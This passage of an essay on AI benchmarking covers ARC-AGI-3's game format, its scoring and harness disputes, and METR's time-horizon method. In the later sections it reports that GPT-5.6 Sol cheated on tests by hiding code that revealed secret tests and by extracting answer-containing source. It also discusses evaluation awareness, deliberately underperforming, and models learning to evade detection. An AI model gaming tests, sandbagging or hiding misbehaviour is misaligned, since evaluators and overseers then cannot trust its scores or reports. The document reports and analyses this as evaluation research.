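Models can practise for the ARC tests after all, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. The paper is from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the working that led to correct ones. After millions of these, the test's hidden puzzles are no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not any company intended it.

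Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation sends each puzzle to a model as a grid of numbers, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta in its working, matching ARC's colour code. That's good evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles. It doesn't show how much they raised its score, and I doubt anyone outside Google could work that out.

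### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of games instead of static puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and work differently, so that practising on the public games helps less. To show how little a public score means, the foundation published a program that, like a small version of Block's lookup table, replays moves people had made and gets 100 per cent on all 25 public games.

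Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

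The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

where "human moves" is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. If they needed 10 moves and the AI needed 20, it gets 25 per cent. A cap stops a very short solution from counting for much more than a human one. Later levels also carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the result and the last for 5/15. An AI that completed the first three levels with twice as many moves as people would score 0.25 × 6/15, or 10 per cent.

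The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that completed every level just inside this limit would score only about 4 per cent. The formula counts only moves, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

No model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its March release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the first published results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent. In the foundation's April revision, which used a less demanding human baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent.

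Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16 per cent in July, about four times the previous record of 7.8 per cent, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games, called Witness, on which the model improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games would explain these results, but they don't prove that it happened.

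### Two scores for one model

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different results on the same hidden games when tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort, and the table shows three of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
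|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The provider's harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarised the history when it grew too long. The harness made more difference than the effort setting, as Astra did better with the provider's harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

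OpenAI had noticed the same problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. Its researchers read some of the attempts and found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed these two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

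ARC Prize defends the standard harness, arguing that it tests every company's model under the same conditions and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its customers don't use models that way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts much of OpenAI's argument. He rules out software that contains knowledge of the test, but allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them.

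So 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, while 99.9 per cent better reflects what it can do in something like normal use. The higher figure is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, who kept their memories between moves. Mixing the two makes no sense. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

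Using the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but says Astra has now passed that test. But the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 a game plus a $5 bonus for finishing it.

Even so, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win, unlike most problems at work. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two results in late October, and pointed out that they don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

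Companies that sell harnesses benefit from reporting large gains, so their figures should be treated with more caution. Strands Agents says its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If that score came from the public games, it would mean very little, since a program that replays human moves scores slightly higher.

### Turning human hours into a score

A puzzle score doesn't tell an employer how much work a model could take over. METR, which ran the trial with software developers, tries to answer that question by measuring tasks in human working time. Its method has three steps:

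1. People with suitable skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the point where the chance is 50 per cent.

That point is the model's time horizon. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

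Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

People often misread this number. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours; it may finish in ten minutes. The model also fails half of all four-hour tasks, so you can't rely on it to complete any particular one. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon of the model in the example would be only one hour.

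The human times matter as much as the model's results. If METR's testers took twice as long as someone who knew the project well, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be the same. METR's original 2025 chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months. Growth has been faster in recent years, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months.

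To place the 50 per cent point accurately, METR also needs tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for a horizon of several days.

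Lee's other objection concerns construct validity. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check their results, whereas a task at work often depends on other people, its goal may shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether it's finished. The maintainers who rejected about half of the patches that had passed automated tests did so for reasons that this kind of scoring leaves out.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270

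Scoring by results still requires someone to decide what counts as a result. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

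METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can produce very different success rates, depending on how you count cheating. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, cheats in four attempts and succeeds in three of the other six. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if you ignore those four attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The longest tasks are also the rarest, so this choice can move the fitted curve a very long way when a model cheats on them.

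METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model will do a job as asked, and on that measure Sol was about level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But it may understate what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks, while counting those attempts as successes gives the model credit for cheating.

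METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. So the organisation with perhaps the best-known numerical measure of AI progress had to rely on expert judgement. METR also says that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the people who write the tests can influence the score in this way too.

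### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. METR found that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Testers therefore can't assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work, although this finding doesn't establish that Sol changed its behaviour as a result.

A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on its results. Suppose a model cuts corners in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes for real work, but never in those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real work for a test, it will cut corners in 2 per cent of tests and 9.5 per cent of real work. In principle, a model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test.

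METR found Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour, which suggested that it would notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid being caught. METR says that testing such a model before its release can't show outsiders whether it behaves well or hides its bad behaviour. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

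Reading a model's private reasoning can help, and METR had access to Sol's. This works only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model plans to do, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on how its reasoning looks. If a company penalised a model for writing down that it planned to cheat, the model might simply stop writing it down.

### Should people still be the judges?

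In 2020 the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argued that machines should replace people in AI evaluation, both as the standard to imitate and as the judges. Researchers kept designing tests that people could pass and machines couldn't, then replacing each test once a machine caught up. This approach reveals little about machines that are better than people. He proposed using programs as judges, which could learn to look for a system's weaknesses. He also proposed comparing systems by how similarly they behave.

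He and David Dowe had already published a test for any kind of intelligence in 2010, which Levesque and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own. The test relies on some patterns having shorter descriptions than others. The sequence 01010101 can be described as "repeat 01", while an irregular sequence may need a description as long as itself. A tester can therefore use description length to set a problem's difficulty, without asking whether people find it hard.

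Several results support him. Classifiers found differences between human and machine writing that human judges missed, and evaluators approved answers that a fixed answer key would have marked wrong. ARC-AGI-3 also shows a problem with using human performance as the standard. Astra now uses fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level, so a capped score based on human moves can barely distinguish it from a better model.

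But a program that judges results has to be given a standard for a good one, and people have repeatedly found faults that the scores didn't reveal. OpenAI's staff discovered the missing memory by reading what Sol had done. Both models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had scored under half a per cent, and scores that close to zero don't show why a model failed. The foundation went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the models had gone wrong.

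Kocijan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Winograd schemas. They doubt that many small questions of one type can ever test common sense adequately, and suggest using longer tasks with free answers or having a person question the system interactively. An examiner who suspects that a model has memorised the trophy sentence can ask about a cello and a car boot, then ask what would happen if the cello were made of rubber. Pfungst tested Clever Hans this way, choosing each test based on the results of the last. This method is slow, and different examiners will ask different things, which Levesque wanted to avoid.

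A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude described carrying the 1 when adding numbers, but its internal computation had done something else. The psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni have proposed questioning models about their reasoning and then checking the answers by looking for matching components inside the program.

METR has brought human scorers back for some of its hardest tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it calls preliminary, used only five tasks, one of them based on a set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, progress on tasks that software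 can check remained exponential, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

That last result is the opinion of people who design evaluations for a living. They are well placed to know what would be useful to them, but they may also have firm ideas about how an evaluation should look. One way to test whether those ideas affected their judgement would be to mix in designs by human researchers and hide who wrote which, as METR did when maintainers reviewed code.
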